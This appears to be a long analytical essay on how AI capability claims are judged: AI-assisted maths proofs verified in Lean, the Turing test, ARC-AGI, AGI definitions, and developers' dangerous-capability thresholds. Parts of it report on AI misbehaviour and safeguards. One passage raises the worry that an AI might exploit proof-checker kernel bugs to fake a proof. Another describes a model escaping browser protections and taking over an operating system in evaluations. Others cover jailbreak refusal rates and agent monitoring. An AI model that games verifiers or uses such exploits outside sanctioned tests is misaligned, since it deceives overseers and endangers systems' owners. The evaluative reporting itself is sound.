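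In a more systematic search, a higher share of the apparent successes, more than half, were not new. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems marked open and reported on 13 of them. Quanta Magazine says the team solved four and that the other nine had forgotten older solutions. *From Solvers to Research* gives the split as five and eight, perhaps because someone found another old solution between the two counts.

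For the same reason, a rising number of solved problems is a poor measure of AI's ability. *Erdős problems in the AI era*, a website that tracks Bloom's database, shows 576 resolved problems on October 17, 2026, 224 more than in its first snapshot in September 2025. The rise includes 54 problems that were already resolved when Bloom's site added them. Others changed status because people solved them or because somebody found a solution in an old paper.

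### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. If the hypothesis is true, it gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

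Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that wrong proofs of the hypothesis appear every year. Alpöge's claimed proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. It came with a four-page note but no conventional paper. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does this, because there are far too many steps for a person.

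The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four tests from Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the proof.

The first test is whether the statement in the code means what people think it means. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* ≠ *c<sup>n</sup>*. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it. The opposite mistake, a definition that accidentally makes a theorem trivial, is more dangerous because Lean will accept a valid proof of something worthless.

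Alpöge and Claude could not have made the target easier, because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported the formal statement more than a year and a half earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Few quantum or human-level claims have had a threshold that outsiders fixed so exactly and so far in advance.

The second test is whether the code compiles, and the third is whether it proves that exact statement. Dozens of people compiled it, and two independent tools found its final theorem identical to Mathlib's version.

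The last test is whether the proof is valid. Lean accepts a proof only if every step passes a small program called the kernel, but a kernel can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in these bugs in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has never seen one do so without being asked. The communities therefore ran the proof through several checkers written by different people. Two of these, including one Breitner wrote, each come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that the checker cannot accept a false proof.

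Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately found that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumption hidden in the 175,187 files. On November 25, a group at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which is less than a two-hundredth of the original length and also passed Rubinstein's checks.

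The Riemann hypothesis follows from the axioms that mathematicians already use. Learning this took about a day, while years passed before anyone checked Google's extrapolated score for Sycamore by direct calculation.

The presence of Lean code does not guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers that had none. Among 290 results with Lean code, Xena found about 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and the papers may well be right.

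### What a proof checker cannot settle

A checker examines only the finished proof. The same 17 million lines would pass whether Claude had worked from one short request or Alpöge had supplied every important idea. The proof therefore shows conclusively that Alpöge and Claude together could prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence of what Claude could do with a less expert partner or with none. To learn more, outsiders would need a record of how the work was done, or a chance to test the same model on a similar problem.

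Even for Problem 728, accounts of the process differ. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* credits the proof to Aristotle, an AI system from the startup Harmonic, and reports that Tao vouched that the AI had worked autonomously. In Quanta Magazine's account, Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, found the solution with GPT-5.2 Pro and used Aristotle to certify it. They had learned that the model made little progress when told a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make problems seem easier than they were. Whether that counts as autonomous depends on the definition, which can't be settled by checking the proof.

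In October 2026, OpenAI announced 372 results that solved open problems or made substantial progress on them. OpenAI says almost all of them came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). If true, this is better evidence of independent ability than the proofs alone, but outsiders cannot yet test the claim because OpenAI has not released the model.

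A correct proof also doesn't show how often the system would succeed again. Suppose two companies each publish ten correct proofs, one after trying 12 problems and the other after trying 5,000. All twenty proofs would pass a checker, even though the first system succeeded 83% of the time and the second 0.2%. Tao's wiki doesn't count failed attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it. A DeepMind team did report one in May 2026. Its best agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

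The research group Epoch AI designed a benchmark to measure this. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes its 68 significant problems, which Bloom selected and which were all open as of August 2026. Each has a formal statement in Lean, which an AI system must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. Because the list is public, failures can be counted as well as successes.

People may also accept a proof without understanding it. Five days after the release, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that there was still no complete human explanation. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, relies on thirteen statements that it does not itself prove in conventional terms. The lack of a complete explanation matters to mathematicians, but it is no reason to doubt the theorem.

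Checking that an answer is correct does not rule out that a rival could also have produced it. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem. Both projects relied heavily on Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Two groups can both have correct proofs, so verifying one group's proof is no evidence that the other group would have failed. The same limitation applied to BlueQubit's peaked circuits, where a quantum computer returned the correct answer and a classical computer later found it too.

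### From factored numbers to missing abilities

Factoring a number is the simplest example of a result that can be checked directly. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication. For a number with 600 digits, the search may be infeasible, while a computer can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second. A formal proof is slightly harder to check, because someone must also confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem.

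| Claim | What outsiders can check | What could still overturn or narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| "Our machine factored this number" | That the factors multiply to give the number | Evidence that the company knew the factors already |
| "Our model proved this open problem" | The statement and every step of the proof | An older solution, or more human help than reported |
| "Our model scored 90% on this benchmark" | The score, if they have the model and the questions | Wrong official answers, leaked questions, or a measure that misses the ability |
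| "Our model is as good as these people" | The model's answers and the records of the human test | A rematch with other people or fairer conditions |
| "Our model cannot do this" | The attempts that testers made | One success by any method the claim covers |

In the first two rows, readers can check the answer directly, but they need separate evidence of who or what produced it. For example, a company could multiply two large primes and then announce that its quantum computer had factored the product. To rule this out, someone else should choose the number and keep the factors secret. Even then, a correct answer would not show that ordinary computers could not find it.

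Benchmark scores are harder to confirm because they summarise many answers, and someone has to grade each one. Outsiders can repeat the test if they have access to the same model, as Martínez did with GPT-4's multiple-choice bar exam. But getting the same score confirms only the measurement. A claim of human parity also depends on a measurement of people, which is expensive to repeat.

Testers who claim that AI lacks an ability can publish only their failed attempts as evidence. For example, before November 20, 2026, nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, with or without AI. Someone could have cited this to argue that AI could not help prove it, but a single AI-assisted proof would have refuted the argument.

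## Changing the criterion after a claim has been made

Few thresholds are as firm as the formal statement that Alpöge and Claude proved. When a machine reaches a looser threshold, critics often propose a stricter one, and supporters of the claim accuse them of moving the goalposts, or changing the standard because it was met.

People also change standards for better reasons. They may find that a measure is faulty, like the BoolQ answer key that marked a careful reader wrong on a question about shower gel. They may correct a baseline, as Martínez did by comparing GPT-4 with first-time bar exam takers. Or they may ask a new question, such as whether a quantum computer that wins at a task with no practical use can also do something useful. A new question doesn't change the answer to the old one, and a critic who raises it should say so.

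Outsiders can rarely see why somebody changed a standard, but they can check three things:

- Did the critic state the new standard before anyone knew the result?
- Does the critic apply it to both sides, including their own work and the people in the comparison?
- Would the critic accept a success under it, and can they say what a success would look like?

A late change can still be fair, because an error in a test can't be corrected until someone finds it. Läubli and colleagues began judging whole articles only after Microsoft had announced human parity in translation, but they put the human and machine versions through the same procedure, and a tie would have supported Microsoft. When claimants loosen a standard or AI developers rewrite their own safety policies, the same questions apply: whether the new standard is applied evenly, and whether the result could still go against them.

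### Supremacy, advantage and utility

IBM's two responses to Google's 2019 claim show the difference. In his October 2019 blog post *Quantum supremacy*, Aaronson recalls that when Google's paper leaked, IBM at first dismissed quantum supremacy as a milestone. A month later, IBM published its estimate that Summit could do the same task in two and a half days. IBM could have made the first response to any result. In the second, it accepted Google's goal and disputed the baseline, which Aaronson thought "much, much better".

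Preskill's 2012 definition did not mention usefulness, and Aaronson's post warned that the term does not imply useful applications or the ability to break encryption. According to The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Advantage Has Likely Been Achieved*, usefulness became an informal requirement only after the first supremacy claims. The article calls such requirements reasonable for the field's next phase but objects to applying them to earlier experiments. That seems right, because usefulness is a new question. Renaming "supremacy" to "advantage" may have added to the confusion, since "advantage" suggests a benefit to somebody.

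A quantum computer can have either advantage or "utility" without the other, although utility is sometimes described as the next step up from advantage. In a comment on Hangleiter's article, the founder of an agricultural technology company gave the example of planning a drone's spraying route over 5,000 acres of vineyards. The founder did not care whether a classical computer could do the job. The quantum machine would be worth having if it helped to cut costs by 5% more than a classical program did alone. Random circuit sampling is an example of advantage without utility.

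Some other demands are older than the results they now apply to. Hangleiter requires that a quantum computer's lead grow disproportionately as the problem gets larger. Aaronson had already applied this standard to D-Wave's early machines, and was unimpressed because nobody had made a convincing case that their speed-up would increase. In 2019 he applied it to Google's Sycamore and found that the machine met it, because each added qubit would make IBM's method much harder to run. Since he used the same standard in both cases, it is hard to accuse him of changing the criterion to suit the result.

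The demand for validation is a more mixed case. Lanes and colleagues, from IBM and PASQAL, published it in 2025, years after the sampling experiments that they call unsubstantiated, but the concern is older. Aaronson reviewed Google's paper for *Nature* in August 2019, two months before the announcement, and his main complaint was that nobody had directly verified the outputs behind the largest speed-ups. Google then added a paragraph about a smaller speed-up that it had verified. Aaronson treated the missing verification as a weakness in the evidence but still accepted the result, whereas Lanes and colleagues made validation part of the definition.

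Their standard does better on the other two questions. It applied to IBM's own sampling experiment of July 2026, which came with a guaranteed minimum fidelity. Lanes and colleagues also listed what would satisfy them, including rigorous error bars and answers that a classical computer can check. They made the threshold easier to reach in one respect, by counting better cost-effectiveness or accuracy as an advantage, not only speed. Their rule is fair for experiments after 2025. For older experiments, it gives a reason to doubt the evidence but does not show that a classical computer could have matched the results.

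### Two polls and a disease

Disagreement over terms makes it hard to interpret what experts believe. Hangleiter asked two audiences, one at a research institute's annual retreat and one at a physics programme, whether anyone had achieved quantum advantage. Most of the people there were experimental and theoretical physicists, and Hangleiter had expected nearly all of them to say yes, but fewer than half of each audience did.

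Hangleiter asked only that one question, so somebody could have answered no because a classical computer had caught up with Sycamore, because they distrusted the estimated scores, or because they wanted a useful task. In the discussions afterwards, people criticised both the experiments and the concept. The polls show that the field had not agreed on an answer, but they do not show how much of the disagreement was about what the machines had done.

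An expert can also change their answer over time without changing the standard. Aaronson wrote in 2019 that quantum supremacy would be "more like eradicating measles" than like the moon landing, which happened once and was then clear to everyone for good. Like eradication, supremacy could be achieved, lost for a while and achieved again. Someone who said in 2020 that Sycamore was ahead and in 2024 that it was behind would have been right both times.

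Aaronson expected such reversals to be temporary, because IBM's plan to store the whole calculation on disk would need 33 Summits for 60 qubits and enough of them to fill a city for 70. The programs that eventually beat Sycamore worked differently, but his general prediction has held up, because no one has refuted Google's larger experiments of 2023. If we accept the estimated scores of those experiments, quantum computing as a whole probably never lost its lead.

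### The Turing test

The best-known threshold in AI dates from 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game" to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and must pick out the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) found that interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations.

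The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reports 1,023 usable games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games only when its instructions told it to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. With minimal instructions it won 36%, which was not significantly better than the 23% won by ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

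Whether a machine passes the Turing test depends on the threshold used. Turing's criterion was that the machine should fool interrogators as often as a man pretending to be a woman would. He is often quoted as saying that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000. If that prediction were the pass mark, GPT-4.5 would have passed even with minimal instructions, since interrogators were right only 64% of the time in that condition.

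Before collecting data, Jones and Bergen decided that a model would pass unless it won significantly less than half of its games. Like Microsoft's definition of parity in translation, this criterion is easier to meet in a small study. They partly guarded against this by including ELIZA, which interrogators reliably spotted. They also tested a stricter criterion, a win rate significantly above half, which GPT-4.5 with its persona also met in both groups.

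Critics could reasonably ask for games longer than five minutes. Jones and Bergen responded with a second set of games, this time lasting 15 minutes, and again registered their hypotheses in advance. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which also won at least half the time. This is a good way to tighten a standard because the experimenters committed to accepting whatever the longer test showed.

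In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen now says the results force a rethink of what the test measures, which is increasingly "humanlikeness". Although this rethink came after the machines had won, Bergen does not take back the pass, and the evidence for the new reading comes from the experiment itself. A change of instructions doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making the model more intelligent. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and most often made small talk. They were also looking for a person, so a model could gain by making mistakes.

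*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a three-party test in Finland. It then raises two new questions that don't affect that result: which signs of humanness the judges relied on, and whether the same model would pass in other social settings.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet stated his objection to benchmarks before language models started doing well, although the ARC-AGI tests can look like moving goalposts because they have become harder each time AI models caught up. He created the first one in 2019, with puzzles that each required a program to work out a visual rule from a few examples. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts his argument from the same year that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can increase skill with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason.

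The organisers also announced their next test before anyone could have passed it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), published in January, described a planned third version made of interactive games and repeated the series' rule that tasks should be "easy for humans, hard for AI". *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explained in March that the format had to change because even carefully built puzzles stop being useful tests once developers train on data that targets them. The paper described the new test as the only one of its kind that, as far as its makers knew, models had not yet saturated.

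That lasted about six months. ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reported that two leading models scored below 1% in the spring, against a human baseline of 100%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the summer scores, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores.

| Model | When | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
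| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Summer 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, provider's set-up | September 2026 | 99.9% |

The last two rows differ mainly in what information the model could retain. In the standard set-up, it carried forward only the notes it saved. In the provider's set-up, it could also reuse its earlier hidden reasoning, and software condensed long conversations. The run with the better score also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

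The dispute over whether to allow such settings began in the summer, when OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol could beat Opus 5 if testers used them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's ruling that testers may not use software built for the benchmark, but may use general settings open to every customer if they report the settings and the cost. Chollet clarified this after seeing a result, and the clarification favoured the company making the claim. It was still fair, because it applied to every developer and ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores.

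The series passes the first two checks easily but has a problem with the third. If every version consists of tasks that are still hard for AI, no score on any one version can show that a machine has general intelligence, because the next version will contain whatever that machine can't do. This is sensible for a research tool meant to find what is missing, but it makes each test a poor finishing line. People who quoted low ARC-AGI scores as proof that AGI was far away should have explained what a high score would have meant. One possible finishing line would be the day when testers try hard to write tasks that AI can't do, and fail.

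### The argument that general intelligence has arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes. By "human-level" they meant the general competence of individual people, not the best performance of any expert. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains their reasoning, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes key passages and includes replies from philosophers.

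Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do, and they assume that people have it. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible message, would meet this definition, though nobody would call it intelligent. That objection is decades old, so Maudlin was not changing the criterion in response to their claim. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define intelligence by what humans can do, but call it a bias towards humans when critics say that human tasks include controlling a body.

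The next step is to remove requirements that individual people don't meet. A machine doesn't have to be perfect or master every subject, because nobody meets those standards. It also doesn't have to work like a brain or exceed human ability. Few critics dispute this, but several think Chen and colleagues also removed requirements that people do meet. Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence does not need autonomy, because an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. Will Conner replied that general intelligence may well require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that the oracle comparison does not address this. This is a good objection, because people do form goals.

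Chen and colleagues then argue that we judge other people's intelligence from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces this argument to functionalism, a theory of mind that not everyone accepts. Maudlin replies that we also know other people have brains like ours, and that it would be irrational to ignore this. We may therefore need stronger evidence from a machine than from a person.

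Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, goes further, arguing that we know how language models work, at least in outline, and that this is enough to explain what they do without supposing that they understand anything. To establish general intelligence, Vannacci would require behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully account for. The third check is most useful here. Everything a program does comes from its mechanism, so it is hard to see what behaviour could meet the requirement. The requirement also treats machines differently from humans. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, nobody would conclude that people had stopped being intelligent. Maudlin's version asks for more evidence, but not for something impossible.

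The last premise is about the evidence, which Chen and colleagues arrange in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy, at the level of the Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues judge that current models have reached the first two tiers.

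In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that benchmark results don't show flexibility in the real world. They say language models lack persistent goals, rely on people to set up and correct their work, and become unreliable when conditions change slightly. In one comparison, models rated the reliability of news sources much as people did, but the models stayed confident when the evidence was thin, while people often held back.

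Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the criterion. They say AGI has long meant robust competence across many environments, as in a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, and that Chen and colleagues have lowered the standard. The accusation deserves to be taken seriously because the older definition was published long before the results. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't say how robust a system must be. They also object to defining AGI in economic terms but cite a forecast of small productivity gains as evidence that it hasn't arrived, which is not quite consistent.

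They dismissed AI's solutions to Erdős problems as fast searching and recombining of known techniques, an argument that soon became dated. Nine months after the *Nature* comment, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, just the sort of result that Chen and colleagues had placed in their highest tier in advance. The proof doesn't settle how much of the work was Claude's, but the hypothesis is hard to describe as a minor problem that nobody had bothered with.

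*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as if the terms meant the same thing. The distinction matters because companies and researchers have defined the second term in various ways. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear dividing line and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. So they have shown that language models can do a very wide range of intellectual work at the level of educated people. No single result could prove or refute the broader claim, which makes it a weak example of a capability threshold claim.

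### Do sceptics keep retreating?

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* argues that people change the criterion for intelligence once a machine meets it. For decades people treated chess as a measure of thought, but it mattered much less after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, it got little news coverage. The article cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people dismiss each ability as mechanical once a machine acquires it, so as to keep humans special. It also suggests that if someone took today's systems back to 1995, most people would probably call them at least as intelligent as humans.

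The charge of changing the criterion is serious, because a sceptic who can always add another requirement never has to admit being wrong. For example, a commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* pointed out that language models could draw a possum but put the labels for its body parts in the wrong places. Another commenter expected developers to fix this within about three years. If they do, few of the people who cited the possum seem likely to change their minds about intelligence.

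The defence of changing the criterion is that each test was a proxy, an easy measurement that people hoped would track something harder to measure. Among humans, a strong chess player is usually good at learning other things too. Nobody could know whether this would be true of machines until one played strong chess, and Deep Blue could do nothing else. Similarly, the Turing test seemed to require wide knowledge until machines won interrogators over with slang. On this view, the later criterion corrects a flaw that could only be discovered once a machine passed the test.

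A calculation shows how much such a discovery should matter. Suppose someone gives a machine a 10% chance of being generally intelligent, and thinks an intelligent machine would pass a certain test 90% of the time and an unintelligent one 1% of the time. A pass should raise their estimate to 91%. If they then learn that unintelligent machines pass half the time, the estimate should fall to 17%, which is still above the original 10%. Starting from 10%, passes on three unrelated tests of this poor quality would raise it to 39%. So a sceptic may reasonably discount each test, but is wrong to count a long series of passes as nothing. People can reasonably disagree about how unrelated the tests are.

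Standards can also appear to rise when nobody has changed theirs. Imagine ten sceptics who each name one requirement and keep to it, from good chess to a great scientific discovery. Whenever a machine meets a requirement, the sceptic who named it changes sides. The remaining sceptics always want something harder, so anyone following the debate would see the requirement go up every few years. It's therefore better to check what a particular person said earlier than to accuse sceptics in general. Chollet has a good record of keeping to his earlier criteria. The history of the term AGI can be read as evidence for either side. Scientific American dates the term to 1997 and treats it as a product of rising standards, but that is still decades before the language models that people now judge by it.

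### Who decides that AGI has arrived

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a contract provision, in force for several years, that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but a contract needs a more exact definition. According to documents reported in December 2024, the companies had agreed that AGI would mean systems able to earn OpenAI's early investors the maximum profits they were due, about $100 billion in total. Profit is easier to measure, but a product can be very profitable without being generally intelligent, or the reverse.

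On October 28, 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed the procedure for declaring AGI. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032, even if the panel verified AGI sooner.

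OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and an outside panel was a sensible check. But the announcement did not name the panel's members or define AGI, so outsiders could not have told whether the panel was applying a standard set in advance or choosing one to suit the case. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

Two months later, the two companies removed most of the panel's purpose. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on April 27, its payments to Microsoft run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. The announcement doesn't mention the research methods either, so the panel could in theory still have something to decide,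 but there is no public sign that it has a role.

In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing with the quoted words. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, thought that "it might be about this model", and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The definition in OpenAI's charter could have been tested by listing the kinds of work that make up most of the economy and comparing Astra with the people who do them, under stated conditions. Brockman's statement doesn't commit OpenAI to any such comparison, so critics have no definite claim to refute.

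## How developers decide that a danger threshold has been crossed

In the same week as Brockman's remark about AGI, OpenAI made the much more definite claim that Astra had reached the company's Critical level of cyberattack ability. Critical is a dangerous-capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI therefore had to strengthen its safeguards after this claim, whereas the remark about AGI created no such obligation.

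### From a description to a safeguard

A safety policy describes a dangerous ability. The developer tests for that ability indirectly, somebody judges from the results whether the model has it, and if it does, the developer applies stronger safeguards. The definitions below come from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

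| Threshold | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | Develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal |
| Anthropic: known types of chemical and biological weapon | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them |
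| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that developing them takes |
| Anthropic: automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress |

A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw its makers do not know about. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, the levels at which a model could pose a higher risk of severe harm without added safeguards.

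The wording of a threshold can matter as much as test results. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) set the threshold for novel weapons at a model that could "significantly help" an expert-backed team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May, Anthropic lowered the required harm to about that of COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but it also required that the model be able to replace world-leading specialists, which makes it harder. A model that helps experts a great deal but cannot replace them does not meet the new definition. Anthropic used this definition in September when it judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold, called CB-2.

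Nobody can test dangerous abilities directly, because that would mean making a weapon or attacking a power station. Developers instead rely on benchmarks, expert assessments and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. Anthropic at first named its tests in advance, but it dropped this approach in October 2024 because fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too soon. From then on, it required a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

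Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold depends heavily on practical details, as a self-review on Anthropic's policy page shows (Anthropic, 2026). In the policy's first year, some tests left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. One group of tests was not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy then required. Anthropic thought the resulting risk was minimal. Under the current policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough.

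### Acting on a 5% chance

If a developer must show that a model is below a threshold, it may have to add safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. A simple calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *C* the cost of needless safeguards, and *L* the loss if the developer misses a real crossing. Adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and leaving them off has an expected cost of *pL*. The developer should therefore add them when

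*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If missing a crossing would be 20 times as bad as adding needless safeguards, a developer should add safeguards when it puts the probability of a crossing above 1/21, or about 5%. At 10%, the expected loss is 0.9*C* with safeguards and 2*C* without them, where *C* is the loss from needless safeguards. The developer could truthfully announce the safeguards and add that the model is probably below the threshold.

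Over ten such decisions, the developer should expect to pay for unneeded safeguards nine times and to prevent a loss of 20*C* once. A record of nine false alarms in ten would therefore be no reason to call the policy a failure.

The cut-off is higher if the safeguards are imperfect. If they prevent only half the loss, it rises to 1/11, or about 9%. The cut-off also depends on the developer's values. A company that considers a missed crossing only twice as bad as needless safeguards would wait until the probability of a crossing reached 33%. So when a developer says it is treating a threshold as crossed, outsiders learn that its estimate passed its own cut-off, which may be far below 50%. Forecasters should therefore estimate the probability that the developer will declare a crossing separately from the probability that the model will have crossed.

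### ASL-3, May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), though it had not found that the model crossed the threshold that required them. The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological and similar weapons for people with basic technical training, and Anthropic said it acted because it could no longer clearly rule out such help.

When Anthropic released Opus 4, the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force allowed the release of a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from every threshold, or if it had passed a threshold and had the required safeguards. A model that was close to a threshold and might or might not have crossed it did not clearly meet either condition. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as if it had crossed the threshold and applied the required safeguards, which included programs that screen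 conversations for dangerous content, rewards for people who find ways around them, and stronger protection against theft of the model.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security part of ASL-3 so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main danger was many people getting past the model's safeguards, and that they were more likely to do this with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than with a stolen copy of the model. The explanation is plausible, but the change invites suspicion because Anthropic made it just before it had to meet the standard.

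Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and that claim would be hard to overturn. Even if later tests showed that the model had been well below the threshold, the claim would still have been true when Anthropic made it. A critic would have to show that Anthropic already had enough evidence to rule out a crossing.

### Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI took longer to reach a conclusion about Astra, but it acted before reaching one. On August 7, after a few days of strong test results, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent.

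OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) replaced "cannot rule out" with a finding that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during it found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

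Working attacks are strong evidence because others can confirm that they work. But the definition requires a model to develop them for "many" systems without human intervention. The September 1 announcement described results for one browser and one operating system, and did not specify how much the experts had guided the model. OpenAI judged that these examples were enough, which seems reasonable because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software in ordinary use.

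OpenAI released Astra two days later. The Critical level requires stronger safeguards during development and before release, but allows release once the company considers them sufficient. In a test of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI also relied on separate monitoring and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

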